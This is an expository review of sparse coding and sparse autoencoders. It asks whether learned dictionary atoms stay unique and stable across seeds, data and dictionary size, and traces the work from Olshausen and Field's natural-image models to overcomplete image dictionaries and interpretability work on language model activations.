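# Whether learned sparse dictionary features stay stable and unique as the dictionary grows

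## Dictionaries, sparse codes, and three tests of a learned feature

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions learned from data so that any given input can be rebuilt from just a few of them. Neuroscientists have trained such dictionaries on photographs of natural scenes since the 1990s, as a model of early visual cortex. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now train them on the internal activity of language models, hoping that each direction will correspond to one thing the network represents. In both fields, researchers choose the number of directions before training, with no obvious way to determine it from the data. This choice matters if the directions change as the dictionary grows, because a direction that looks like a detector for vertical edges or legal citations may then be a product of the chosen size and reveal little about the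 cortex or the network.

A simple cell is a neuron in the primary visual cortex. Its receptive field is the small region of the visual scene, with its pattern of light and dark, that changes the cell's firing. The pattern is typically an edge or bar at one position, orientation and scale. A language model's activations are the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that the network computes at each layer for each piece of input text.

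### The sparse coding objective

Let x be the input, a column of n numbers. The dictionary is a matrix D with n rows and m columns. Each column dᵢ is one learned direction, or atom, and the sparse code z is the list of m weights, mostly zero, that rebuilds x:

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned D from small patches of natural images by minimising a cost with two parts:

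‖x − Dz‖² + λ · [S(z₁) + S(z₂) + … + S(zₘ)]

The squared error measures how far the rebuilt patch lies from the original. The function S penalizes activity, more so when it is spread across many weights than when it is concentrated in a few, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Using |z|, log(1 + z²) or −exp(−z²) for S gave qualitatively similar results. Training reduces the sum of the error and the weighted penalty by alternating between two steps. The algorithm first holds D fixed and adjusts z for each patch until the sum nearly stops falling. It then moves the atoms slightly in the direction that lowers the sum averaged over many patches. The atoms start from random values generated from a number called the seed.

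Overcompleteness is the ratio m/n. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input, which for images can be well below the pixel count because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. The ratio gets large in interpretability work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 atoms on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, giving ratios from 1 to 128.

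When the atoms outnumber the dimensions, an input generally has infinitely many exact codes, and the penalty determines which one is used. For example, with two-dimensional inputs and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the input (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms. That code has a penalty of 2 if S is the absolute value. The input is also √2 times the diagonal atom, which has a penalty of about 1.41. Any blend of these two codes is also exact, but using the diagonal atom alone gives the lowest penalty. Without that atom, the input needs the other two. The codes therefore depend on which atoms are available, and because the codes also shape the atoms during training, changing the dictionary's size can disturb atoms that already worked well.

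The most literal penalty is L0, the number of non-zero weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that finding the best code under a limit on L0 is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. The usual substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute weights, which has a slope that an optimiser can follow but biases the weights towards zero. Suppose an input is one atom of length one, scaled by a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the rebuilt input is always too small, and an atom present at a strength below λ/2 drops out altogether.

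### Sparse autoencoders

Solving for z afresh on every input is too slow for the billions of activation vectors that a language model supplies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns the dictionary and computes the code in a single pass:

z = σ(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder has parameters W and b, the decoder has parameters D and c, and training adjusts all four together to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. The columns of D are again the atoms. A latent is a hidden unit together with its row of W and its column of D. It is active on an input when its weight zᵢ is above zero.

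The function σ makes the code sparse. In a ReLU SAE, it sets negative values to zero, and an L1 term in the loss pushes most of the remaining values down. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty, only the squared error and usually a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid L1 shrinkage. Leask and colleagues note that TopK is rigid because every input gets k active latents, however simple or complicated it is. In a ReLU SAE, the number of active latents varies by input, and researchers report the average L0.

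When an encoder computes the code in one pass, the atoms alone may not determine the code. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally accurately but activate different latents on the same inputs. Two SAEs with identical atoms may therefore encode the same text differently.

### When two dictionaries are the same

Some differences between dictionaries mean nothing. Shuffle the atoms, shuffle the weights to match, and Dz stays as it was, so nobody can compare two SAEs by lining up latent 17 of one with latent 17 of the other. Double an atom's length and halve its weight, or flip the sign of both, and again nothing happens. In symbols, for any permutation matrix P and any diagonal matrix Λ without zeros on its diagonal,

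(DPΛ)(Λ⁻¹Pᵀz) = Dz

Training normally fixes the scale of the atoms. This is necessary under an L1 penalty, because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty at will by lengthening its atoms and shrinking their weights. Leask and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with the usual remedy, which is to hold every atom at length one. In their 1996 model, Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths of the atoms so that every weight had the same variance.

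Whether a feature's sign matters depends on whether its weights can be negative. They can be in the image model, so d and −d are interchangeable there. The usual ReLU and TopK codes cannot be negative, so a latent for d and a latent for −d respond to opposite inputs. Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many such opposed pairs in trained SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, nonetheless count two SAE dictionaries as equivalent when their atoms agree up to order and any non-zero scaling, including negative scaling, and they measure similarity with the absolute cosine. That rule suits image dictionaries, but between SAEs it could pair two latents with opposite meanings. It is unclear how often this inflates published figures.

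Many interpretability researchers want more from a dictionary than accurate reconstruction of its inputs. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical when it is unique, complete and indivisible. Unique means that only one such set exists, apart from trivial changes of order, sign and scale. Complete means that the set includes every feature the network uses. Indivisible, which they also call "atomic", means that no unit breaks down into smaller meaningful parts. A set can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a dictionary that came back identical after every retraining could still miss half the features, or combine the same two features into one unit every time. Song and colleagues accordingly treat repeatability as a prerequisite, to be established before completeness or indivisibility.

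### Size, seed and training data

Researchers test uniqueness by changing part of the training setup, retraining, and looking for the old atoms in the new dictionary. What a failure means depends on what they changed, and researchers do not always distinguish these cases. For example, Song and colleagues list feature splitting as a symptom of inconsistency between runs that differ only in their random start, but feature splitting involves a change in dictionary size, with several narrower latents in a larger SAE replacing a broad latent in a small one.

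A size test compares dictionaries with different numbers of atoms trained on the same data. If an atom in the small dictionary has no counterpart in the large one, it may combine several things that the small dictionary had too few atoms to represent separately. But other quantities, such as sparsity, tend to change with size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, raised k from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew from 512 atoms to 131,072, then repeated the comparison with k fixed at 128. Leask and colleagues kept the penalty coefficient constant, and L0 rose from 35.2 in their smallest GPT-2 dictionary to 43.9 in their largest. The random start also changes, because a dictionary of 2m atoms cannot begin from exactly the same weights as a dictionary of m atoms. Some of the difference between two sizes might also have appeared between two runs of the same size,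 so isolating the effect of size requires a same-size retraining for comparison.

A seed test retrains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at the same size and on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also kept the data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They attribute the disagreement they found between SAEs to the nonconvex loss function, which has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different ones. Sharing starting weights can also produce agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 language models, began from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose judged that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers likely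 depended on this.

A data test compares dictionaries trained on different data. Peng and colleagues compared an SAE trained on datasets built from Wikipedia with one trained on other datasets. They also compared two SAEs whose datasets they had divided at random. A missing atom is least alarming in this kind of test, because a dictionary trained on a corpus that hardly mentions chemistry gains little from atoms for chemistry. The theory they were testing predicts overlap only among features that are common in both corpora.

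### How close counts as a match

None of these tests yields a number until someone decides when two atoms are the same. The standard measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest rule takes each atom in one dictionary, finds the atom in the other with the highest cosine, and accepts the pair if the cosine clears a matching threshold, often 0.7. This rule is many-to-one, since several atoms may end up with the same partner. A one-to-one assignment forbids that. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the pairing with the highest total cosine, and Song and colleagues report the average over the resulting pairs:

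(1/m) · max over pairings of Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)|

The choice of matching rule seems to matter little between SAEs of equal size. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one assignment mostly gave each latent its nearest neighbour. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) switched from best cosine to one-to-one assignment and got a nearly identical set of matched features, with an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978.

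The choice of matching rule can matter a great deal when the dictionaries differ in size. If one has 1,000 atoms and the other has 4,000, one-to-one matching can match at most a quarter of the larger dictionary. Many-to-one matching has no such limit and could count four near-copies of one atom from the smaller dictionary as four successes. Peng and colleagues start from the smaller dictionary and use one-to-one matching. They also report a stricter version, which keeps a pair only if neither atom has another partner above the threshold.

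Another approach correlates the activations of two latents over a large set of inputs. It can separate latents that have similar atoms but fire on different text, but it requires running all that text through both SAEs. Leask and colleagues compared cosine similarity with activation correlation on their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries and found that the two measures agreed well above a cosine of 0.5 (a coefficient of determination of 0.87). Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if the encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7.

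Studies that report only an average cosine are harder to interpret, because an average of 0.8 could come from a dictionary in which every atom has a partner at 0.8, or from one in which 70% of atoms recur exactly and the rest have partners at 0.33. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the average best cosine, the fraction above 0.7, and the fraction that meets the encoder-and-decoder criterion.

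A cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous. It allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two atoms, and an atom at the threshold accounts for just under half (0.49) of the squared length of the atom it is matched with. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4, about 66 degrees, for Gemma 2, and chose both values by looking at how transplanted latents affected reconstruction. Counts made at those two thresholds are not comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold and found that a stricter one lowers the share of stable features for every type of SAE they tried, but doesn't change the ranking of the types.

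How lenient a cosine threshold of 0.7 is depends on how densely the atoms cover the space. Suppose eight atoms lie in a plane, 45 degrees apart. Every direction in the plane is then within 22.5 degrees of an atom, a cosine of at least 0.92, so it has a match. Rotating all eight atoms by 22.5 degrees therefore gives a dictionary that has no atom in common with the old one but scores as perfectly stable. Even four atoms at right angles would match every direction, since no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest atom, a cosine of about 0.71.

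In 768 dimensions, by contrast, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in size (1/√768), and the probability that a given pair exceeds 0.7 is below one in 10⁸⁰. Even the best match among 98,304 random atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.16. A match at 0.7 in the full space is therefore strong evidence of shared structure. The same match is very little evidence where atoms are concentrated in a low-dimensional region, as they might be if they all encode one continuously varying quantity, such as the orientation of an edge.

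Trained dictionaries may not fill such regions evenly enough to produce false matches. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained TopK SAEs on it from several seeds. If the learned atoms had spread evenly around the plane, nearly all of them would have matched at 0.7. Instead, the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 nearly always reappeared, so the learned atoms must have tilted out of the plane or left much of it uncovered.

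## Sparse codes of natural images and the first enlarged dictionaries

Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why simple cells respond to small, tilted patterns of light and dark. Several earlier models had used principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. When Olshausen and Field ran it on 8×8-pixel patches of natural scenes, most of the 64 resulting patterns spread across the whole patch and looked nothing like receptive fields. Artificial images that had the contrast of natural scenes at every scale but none of their edges produced the same patterns. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) explain that principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, while capturing a line or an edge takes the joint statistics of at least three. They proposed sparseness as an alternative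 objective because it is sensitive to such structure.

### Training on photographs

The training data were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square. Natural scenes vary much more at coarse scales than at fine ones, so a squared error on the raw pixels would mostly reward getting the broad shading right. Olshausen and Field therefore filtered the photographs first, multiplying the amplitude at each spatial frequency f by

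f · exp(−(f/f₀)⁴), with f₀ = 200 cycles per picture

The factor f raises fine detail to roughly the level of the shading. The exponential removes the finest detail, where the square pixel grid produces artefacts. They then cut out 16×16-pixel patches, so each input was a column of 256 numbers, and trained a dictionary of 192 atoms.

To find the code for a patch, the algorithm changes each weight zᵢ in proportion to

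dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ − (λ/2) S′(zᵢ)

The first term measures how well the atom fits the patch. The second subtracts what the active atoms already account for, so an atom with a large weight lowers the weights of atoms that resemble it. The third pulls the weight towards zero. The code is the set of weights at which the three terms balance, and Olshausen and Field stopped the search once the total cost changed by less than 1%.

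After every 100 patches, the algorithm updates the atoms:

change in dᵢ = η · average of zᵢ(x − Dz)

Here η is a small step size and x − Dz is the part of the patch that the code does not reconstruct. Each update moves an atom slightly towards the errors on patches where it was active. The dictionary settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

The vast majority of the atoms were localized (confined to a small part of the patch), oriented, and bandpass (responsive to a limited range of spatial scales). A few coarse atoms covered more of the patch. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and the average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2. The atoms therefore had the same kinds of properties as simple cells, but the measurements matched only loosely. The codes left an error of 10%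 of the image variance, and their weights were more sharply peaked around zero than with the random starting atoms.

Olshausen and Field also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping Gabor functions, which are striped patterns that fade out from a centre. It recovered the components each time from a random start. This is good evidence that the algorithm finds a sparse list of parts when the data have one, but weaker evidence about photographs, which were not constructed from such a list.

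This dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, a ratio of 0.75, so it was not overcomplete by pixel count. The filter had removed some of the finest detail, so the effective dimensionality was below 256, but Olshausen and Field did not estimate it. Their companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, shows a second dictionary with 144 atoms for 12×12 patches, a ratio of exactly 1. Its atoms are also mostly localized, oriented and bandpass. The two dictionaries look alike as populations, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because the patch size changed too. Individual atoms can't be matched by cosine similarity either, since it is undefined between vectors of 256 and 144 numbers.

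### Why visual cortex might use more units than inputs

The case for larger dictionaries began with anatomy. Signals from the eye reach the primary visual cortex (V1) through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), in *Finding the optimal sparse, overcomplete model for natural images by model selection*, say V1 has 100 to 300 times as many neurons as the relay. Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, cite a more local count, in which about 30 relay neurons project to a block of V1 containing roughly 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons. Thirty V1 neurons could represent the output of 30 relay neurons with one value each, so some other reason is needed to explain why the block has thousands.

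One possible reason to use a larger dictionary is that with more atoms than dimensions, each atom can fit a narrower feature of the data, as Lewicki and Sejnowski argue in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*. Data can also have more causes than dimensions, as when three sound sources reach two microphones. Another possible reason is smoothness. Rentzeperis and colleagues note that an overcomplete code can represent a shift or rotation of the image by gradual changes in its weights. Olshausen and Field pointed out in 1996 that a larger dictionary doesn't have to make the code less sparse, because the sparsity penalty forces a choice between overlapping atoms.

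In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field worked out that this choice would make neurons' responses a nonlinear function of the image. The three atoms from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, show how. Under an absolute-value penalty weak enough to leave the reconstruction exact, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) activate the first and second atoms respectively, each with weight 1. In a linear system, the sum of these inputs, (1, 1), would activate both atoms, but here it activates only the diagonal one. The first atom becomes inactive because of a change elsewhere in the image.

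Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the weak non-linearities that physiologists had observed in simple cells, and they predicted how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes. The argument makes overcomplete codes plausible in cortex, but it does not imply a particular degree of overcompleteness. Non-linearity also does not require an enlarged dictionary. The 1996 model had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, and its receptive fields, when mapped with small spots, already differed somewhat from the atoms. Olshausen and Field attributed most of the difference to sparsification.

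Comparing atoms by cosine similarity does not detect such changes in response. Adding the diagonal atom does not change the atom (1, 0), so the comparison would score it as perfectly preserved even though the input (1, 1) no longer activates it.

### Whether the extra atoms earn their place

If larger dictionaries describe the data better, they should code it more efficiently, using fewer bits to record each input to a given precision. Measuring this required a better learning algorithm. Ideally, the algorithm would maximize the probability that the dictionary assigns to the data, summed over every code that could have produced each input. According to Lewicki and Sejnowski, the 1996 algorithm's approximation of this objective tended to break down at low noise and at higher overcompleteness. Their algorithm instead fits a bell-shaped curve around the best code for each input, so training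 also accounts for how tightly the input constrains its code. On two-dimensional data generated from three or four known directions, it recovered all the directions but estimated their lengths less precisely.

They then applied it to recordings of one speaker reading ten sentences, cut into segments of 64 samples (8 milliseconds), and learned a dictionary of 128 atoms. The learned dictionary needed 2.19 bits per sample, with a spread of 0.59. This was over 40% fewer bits than a standard Fourier dictionary, made of pure tones and also twofold overcomplete, which needed 3.86, with a spread of 0.28. Because both dictionaries had 128 atoms, the result supports learning the atoms over fixing them in advance, but it doesn't show whether 128 learned atoms encode speech more efficiently than 64.

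In *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, Berkes, Turner and Sahani inferred the number of atoms from the data. They cut 9×9-pixel patches from 36 natural images and used principal components analysis to reduce each patch from 81 numbers to 36. Training began with 108 atoms, three times the number of remaining dimensions. Each atom had its own prior distribution favouring small lengths, and the algorithm inferred the strength of each prior from the data. When an atom added too little to the fit, its prior strengthened until the atom's length shrank to zero. This procedure approximates a comparison of marginal likelihoods. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over all settings of a model's parameters, so extra atoms lower it unless they improve the fit enough.

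Berkes and colleagues assumed that the weights follow a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails that is sparser when its parameter α is lower. The family includes the Cauchy distribution, which Olshausen and Field identified with their log(1 + z²) penalty. Across 20 runs at different values of α, the dictionaries kept about 36 to 47 atoms, making them 1 to 1.3 times overcomplete, with slightly more atoms at sparser settings. Berkes and colleagues then compared the sparseness levels using a second, slower method. The best model had α = 2.09, close to the sparsest setting they tried, and its atoms resembled the usual Gabor-like patterns. They concluded that highly overcomplete models with this prior may well be overfitting.

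To check whether the pruning was too aggressive, they tested the method on artificial patches generated from dictionaries of known size. It recovered the right number of atoms when the true ratio was between 0.5 and 2. It undercounted somewhat when the ratio was between 2.5 and 3, but its estimates were still far above 1.3. So if photographs were sums of atoms from a twofold dictionary with Student-t weights, the method would probably have detected that.

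The assumption about the weights is harder to defend, because a Student-t distribution with α near 2 allows occasional enormous weights. Berkes and colleagues doubted that real images contain such extremes, and they warned that the model might become distorted in the range where it scored best. The reduction to 36 dimensions also discarded some image structure that extra atoms might have captured. The result is best read as the right dictionary size for one linear model of small, simplified patches. The following year, Turner and colleagues concluded that linear sparse coding is not enough to explain why cortex has so many more neurons than inputs.

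### Twofold dictionaries and the spread of tuning widths

Rentzeperis and colleagues kept the linear model and changed the penalty. They trained four dictionaries of 500 atoms each, or about two atoms per pixel, on 16×16 patches from 137 photographs. One dictionary used the standard L1 penalty. The other three used penalties closer to a pure count of active atoms, including CEL0, a continuous function with the same best solutions as the count but fewer local minima. They adjusted the settings until all four dictionaries had the same reconstruction error, about a fifth of the image variance. At that error, the L1 code had the most active atoms per patch and CEL0 the fewest.

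To measure how narrowly each atom is tuned to orientation, they recorded its response αₖ to gratings at 36 angles θₖ between 0 and 180 degrees and computed the circular variance:

V = 1 − |Σ αₖ e^(2iθₖ)| / Σ αₖ

Each response becomes an arrow in the plane. Doubling the angle makes responses at 0 and 180 degrees point the same way, as they should, because a grating turned 180 degrees has the same orientation. V is 0 if the atom responds at only one angle, since the combined arrow then has full length, and 1 if it responds equally at all angles, since the arrows then cancel.

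Three of the four dictionaries had similar distributions that peaked at low V, meaning that many of their atoms were sharply tuned. The CEL0 dictionary was more evenly spread between sharp and broad tuning, as are recorded neurons in macaque V1. It also contained round atoms with no preferred orientation, which were generally absent from the other three. When Rentzeperis and colleagues made the L1 code as sparse as the CEL0 code, round atoms also appeared in the L1 dictionary, but the reconstruction error roughly tripled. So the kinds of atom in a dictionary depend on sparsity even when its size and training data stay fixed.

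They also froze each of the four dictionaries and computed codes for it with each of the four penalties. Error and sparsity depended on the penalty used for coding and hardly at all on the dictionary. Dictionaries with visibly different mixtures of atoms therefore performed about equally well, so good performance does not show that any one of them is the correct description of natural images.

Rentzeperis and colleagues did vary the dictionary's size, from 500 to 5,000 atoms, but compared only reconstruction error. The L1 dictionary needed about 5,000 atoms to match the CEL0 dictionary at 500. They took this as evidence that cortex uses something closer to a count penalty, reasoning that V1 divides its neurons among many tasks and has fewer available for each than the hundredfold expansion suggests. The tenfold figure needs some care, however, because they kept the proportion of active atoms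 between 1.05% and 1.32%. That is about 6 active atoms per patch in a dictionary of 500 and about 60 in a dictionary of 5,000, so the large L1 dictionary used ten times as many atoms to rebuild each patch and had ten times as many to choose from.

None of these image studies matched individual atoms between dictionaries of different sizes. They compared the shapes and tuning of whole populations, the number of atoms that survived pruning, or the accuracy and efficiency of the codes. All of these measures can stay the same while every atom changes. For example, if an atom with stripes that repeat every four pixels is shifted one pixel across the stripes, its orientation, bandwidth and length-to-width ratio stay the same, but its cosine with the original is close to zero. If edges in natural images form a continuous family and each dictionary only samples it, a larger dictionary could have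 the same population statistics with almost entirely different atoms.

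## Image dictionaries with ten times as many atoms as input dimensions

Image dictionaries with twice as many atoms as input dimensions still consist mostly of Gabor functions, the striped patches with soft edges that Olshausen and Field found in the 1990s. In *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, Olshausen (2013) reported that other types of atom emerge as this ratio approaches ten. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009) described these types in detail in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*. They trained dictionaries of four sizes on photographs and also varied the sparsity.

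### Ridges, blobs and gratings

They cut about a million 16×16-pixel patches from 50 photographs. Filtering similar to that of the 1996 study left roughly 100 independent dimensions in each 256-pixel patch, so they measured overcompleteness against 100. Their baseline dictionary had 100 atoms. The others were 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, and the largest had 1,024 atoms. Some other studies measure against the number of pixels, which would make the largest dictionary only four times overcomplete.

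The cost function was the squared error plus an L1 penalty, and an iterative thresholding procedure found the code for each patch. Similar atoms compete, as in the 1996 algorithm, but each weight stays at exactly zero until the support for its atom passes a threshold. Olshausen and colleagues could therefore count the non-zero weights and adjust the penalty until an average of 10%, 5% or 1% of the atoms were active. They did this for each percentage at each of the three larger sizes, which gave nine dictionaries to compare with the baseline.

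The baseline atoms looked like Gabor functions. They clustered around a spatial-frequency bandwidth of 1.5 octaves and an orientation bandwidth of 40 degrees, meaning that a typical atom responds to a moderate range of scales and angles. Raising either the overcompleteness or the sparsity broke up this cluster. The change was clearest in the dictionary with 1,024 atoms and 1% of them active, where three families stood out:

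- Ridges are long, thin and contour-like. They are narrowly tuned to orientation but respond to a broad range of scales, because a single line has no repeating stripes to set a frequency.
- Blobs are round spots of various sizes with no preferred orientation.
- Gratings have many parallel stripes and are narrowly tuned to both orientation and frequency.

Olshausen and colleagues thought that ridges probably encode edges and contours, while blobs encode corners, junctions and the ends of lines. A long edge also overlaps any blob along it, but a ridge describes the edge better, so the blob stays inactive. They did not test this directly, but they found that the smallest blobs were spread fairly evenly over the patch and that the ridges covered position and orientation without obvious gaps. The gratings seemed to cover their range only sparsely. Even coverage does not determine the position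 of each atom, since shifting all the blobs by half their spacing would cover the patch about as well.

The effects of dictionary size and sparsity are hard to separate in these results. When 10% of atoms are active, the 1,024-atom dictionary uses about 100 atoms per patch, four times as many as the 2.5-fold dictionary. Reconstruction quality also varied widely. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the variance of the image divided by the variance of the error, ranged from 3.2 to 27 decibels, so the error variance ranged from about 48% of the image variance to 0.2%. The dictionary with the clearest families had 1,024 atoms instead of the baseline's 100, and used about 10 per patch instead of 20. Greater sparsity alone also broke up the Gabor cluster, so new shapes do not require a tenfold dictionary.

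### Whether the Gabor atoms survive

New types of atom can appear whether or not the old ones remain. The 1,024-atom dictionary could contain all 100 baseline atoms plus 924 others, or it could share none with the baseline.

The bandwidth measurements suggest that enlarging the dictionary did more than add new clusters of atoms around the original one, which did not stay in place. But they do not show exactly how many Gabor atoms survived. A Gabor function with a long envelope and barely one stripe looks like a ridge, and one with many stripes looks like a grating, so the share of Gabor-like atoms depends on where the boundary is drawn. Olshausen and colleagues did not report this share. The safest reading is that more specialized shapes replaced moderately tuned Gabor atoms as the typical atoms when the dictionary grew.

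Individual baseline atoms could still have reappeared in the larger dictionaries. Even if all 100 had reappeared exactly, they would have made up only a tenth of the largest dictionary. Olshausen and colleagues could have matched atoms by cosine similarity, since the patches were the same size throughout, but they compared only the distributions of shapes. Interpretability researchers do this kind of matching when they look for novel latents, which are latents in a larger SAE with no counterpart in a smaller one.

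The new shapes also depend on the training objective. In the same paper, Olshausen and colleagues trained a dictionary on patches of nature films, with each unit made of two linked patterns, d and d′. The unit contributes

a · (cos θ · d + sin θ · d′)

to the reconstructed frame. The penalty falls on the amplitude a, which has to be sparse and change slowly from frame to frame, while the phase θ is free to vary. The learned pairs were Gabor-like, with the stripes in d′ displaced by a quarter of a cycle, so changing θ slides the stripes along. No blobs or ridges appeared, even in dictionaries up to four times overcomplete.

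Olshausen and colleagues suggested that the more diverse shapes may not work well for representing moving images smoothly. The comparison is incomplete because they didn't train a tenfold dictionary of this kind, but it is still a reason to doubt that natural scenes are simply made of blobs and ridges.

### Shorter codes and slightly better denoising

Olshausen reported in 2013 that the more diverse dictionaries reconstruct images with a lower L1 norm at a fixed SNR. The weights, sorted from largest to smallest, also decay more steeply, so the first few make up more of the total.

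The lower L1 norm is close to a mathematical necessity. If a large dictionary contains every atom of a small one, any code for the small dictionary also works for the large one, with zeros for the extra atoms and the same error and L1 norm. The best L1 norm at a given SNR therefore can't be higher for the large dictionary. A dictionary trained separately at a larger size need not contain the smaller one, but any successful training run should still produce a lower L1 norm. The lower norm does not show that the added atoms correspond to real components of images.

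Denoising is a more informative test because extra atoms can fit noise as well as image structure. A sparse code should reconstruct the parts of a noisy image that resemble its atoms and drop much of the rest, so extra atoms that mostly captured chance features of the training patches could have made the result worse. Olshausen found modest gains with higher overcompleteness, so the extra atoms captured something useful, but with diminishing returns. Berkes and colleagues, who assumed a different distribution for the weights, had found support for no more than about 1.3 atoms per dimension.

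### Other routes to the shapes in macaque cortex

The new shapes drew interest partly because of a mismatch between learned features and real neurons. Dario Ringach found important differences between the receptive fields of simple cells in macaques and the components learned by independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding, according to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*.

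Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, attributed the mismatch to the form of sparsity. The 1996 model used what they call soft sparseness, which limits the average activity of the population. Their network uses hard sparseness, which limits the number of active neurons (an L0-style limit). With a dictionary only three times overcomplete, it learned small unoriented spots and elongated edge detectors as well as Gabor functions.

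To compare such shapes with recordings, researchers fit a Gabor function to each receptive field:

exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

The exponential is the soft envelope, with width σₓ across the stripes and length σᵧ along them. The stripes have frequency f, and φ sets their position within the envelope. Multiplying σₓ and σᵧ by f gives the width and length in cycles of the stripes. A blob is small on both measures, a ridge is narrow but long, and a grating is wide. Rehn and Sommer compared their model with Ringach's macaque recordings and reported that it accurately predicted the distribution of shapes.

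*A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) found similar shapes with a more biologically realistic network. Its units emit discrete spikes, and each connection changes according to the activity of the two units it joins. Units that often fire together develop stronger mutual inhibition, and each unit adjusts its firing threshold towards a target rate. The network had 1,536 units for 256-pixel patches, making it six times overcomplete by pixel count, and used an average of 75 spikes per patch. Because the spikes are few and come in whole numbers, only a few units can be active at once, which is also a form of hard sparseness.

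The Gabor fit converged for 299 of the model's receptive fields and for 116 of 250 macaque fields. On a plot of width against length, the model's points spanned the region occupied by the macaque points. This shows that the model can produce the observed range of shapes, but its proportions of spots, Gabor functions and edge detectors could still be wrong. The comparison also omits more than half of the recorded cells, including any whose receptive fields were too irregular for a Gabor function. Such cells would be a particularly good test of a dictionary that is said to learn shapes other than Gabor functions.

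The overcompleteness figures in these studies also need adjusting for whether units are signed. Rehn and Sommer's units can take positive or negative values, while a spiking unit can signal only one polarity, so Zylberberg and colleagues treat their sixfold network as analogous to Rehn and Sommer's threefold one. By the same reasoning, an image dictionary with signed weights and a ratio of ten can express as many one-sided directions as an SAE with non-negative codes and a ratio of 20.

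Several other changes alter the atoms' shapes without a large increase in dictionary size. In the twofold dictionaries of Rentzeperis and colleagues, a penalty close to a count of active atoms was enough to produce round atoms. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections* (2016) also used twofold dictionaries, of 256 atoms, but made the atoms themselves sparse, concentrating each one's energy in fewer pixels. When this sparseness was set high, the Gabor functions fitted to the atoms had characteristics of macaque receptive fields that ordinary sparse coding had not reproduced.

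*Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) compared a standard model, in which overlapping atoms add together, with an otherwise identical model in which an atom can hide what lies behind it. The two models learned significantly different receptive fields, and the proportion of round ones also differed.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee the new shapes either. Schultz, Paiton and colleagues (2018), in *Replicating Kernels with a Short Stride Allows Sparse Reconstructions*, learned 32 small patterns and copied each one across the image at regular intervals. With copies every two pixels, the dictionary had eight atoms per pixel, but the learned patterns were still mainly Gabor-like. With copies at every pixel, the ratio rose to 32 and several high-frequency patterns appeared. One likely reason a high ratio isn't enough is that the copies differ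 only in position, so there are only 32 distinct shapes to learn, whereas an ordinary dictionary of 1,024 atoms can have 1,024.

### Speech dictionaries from half to four times complete

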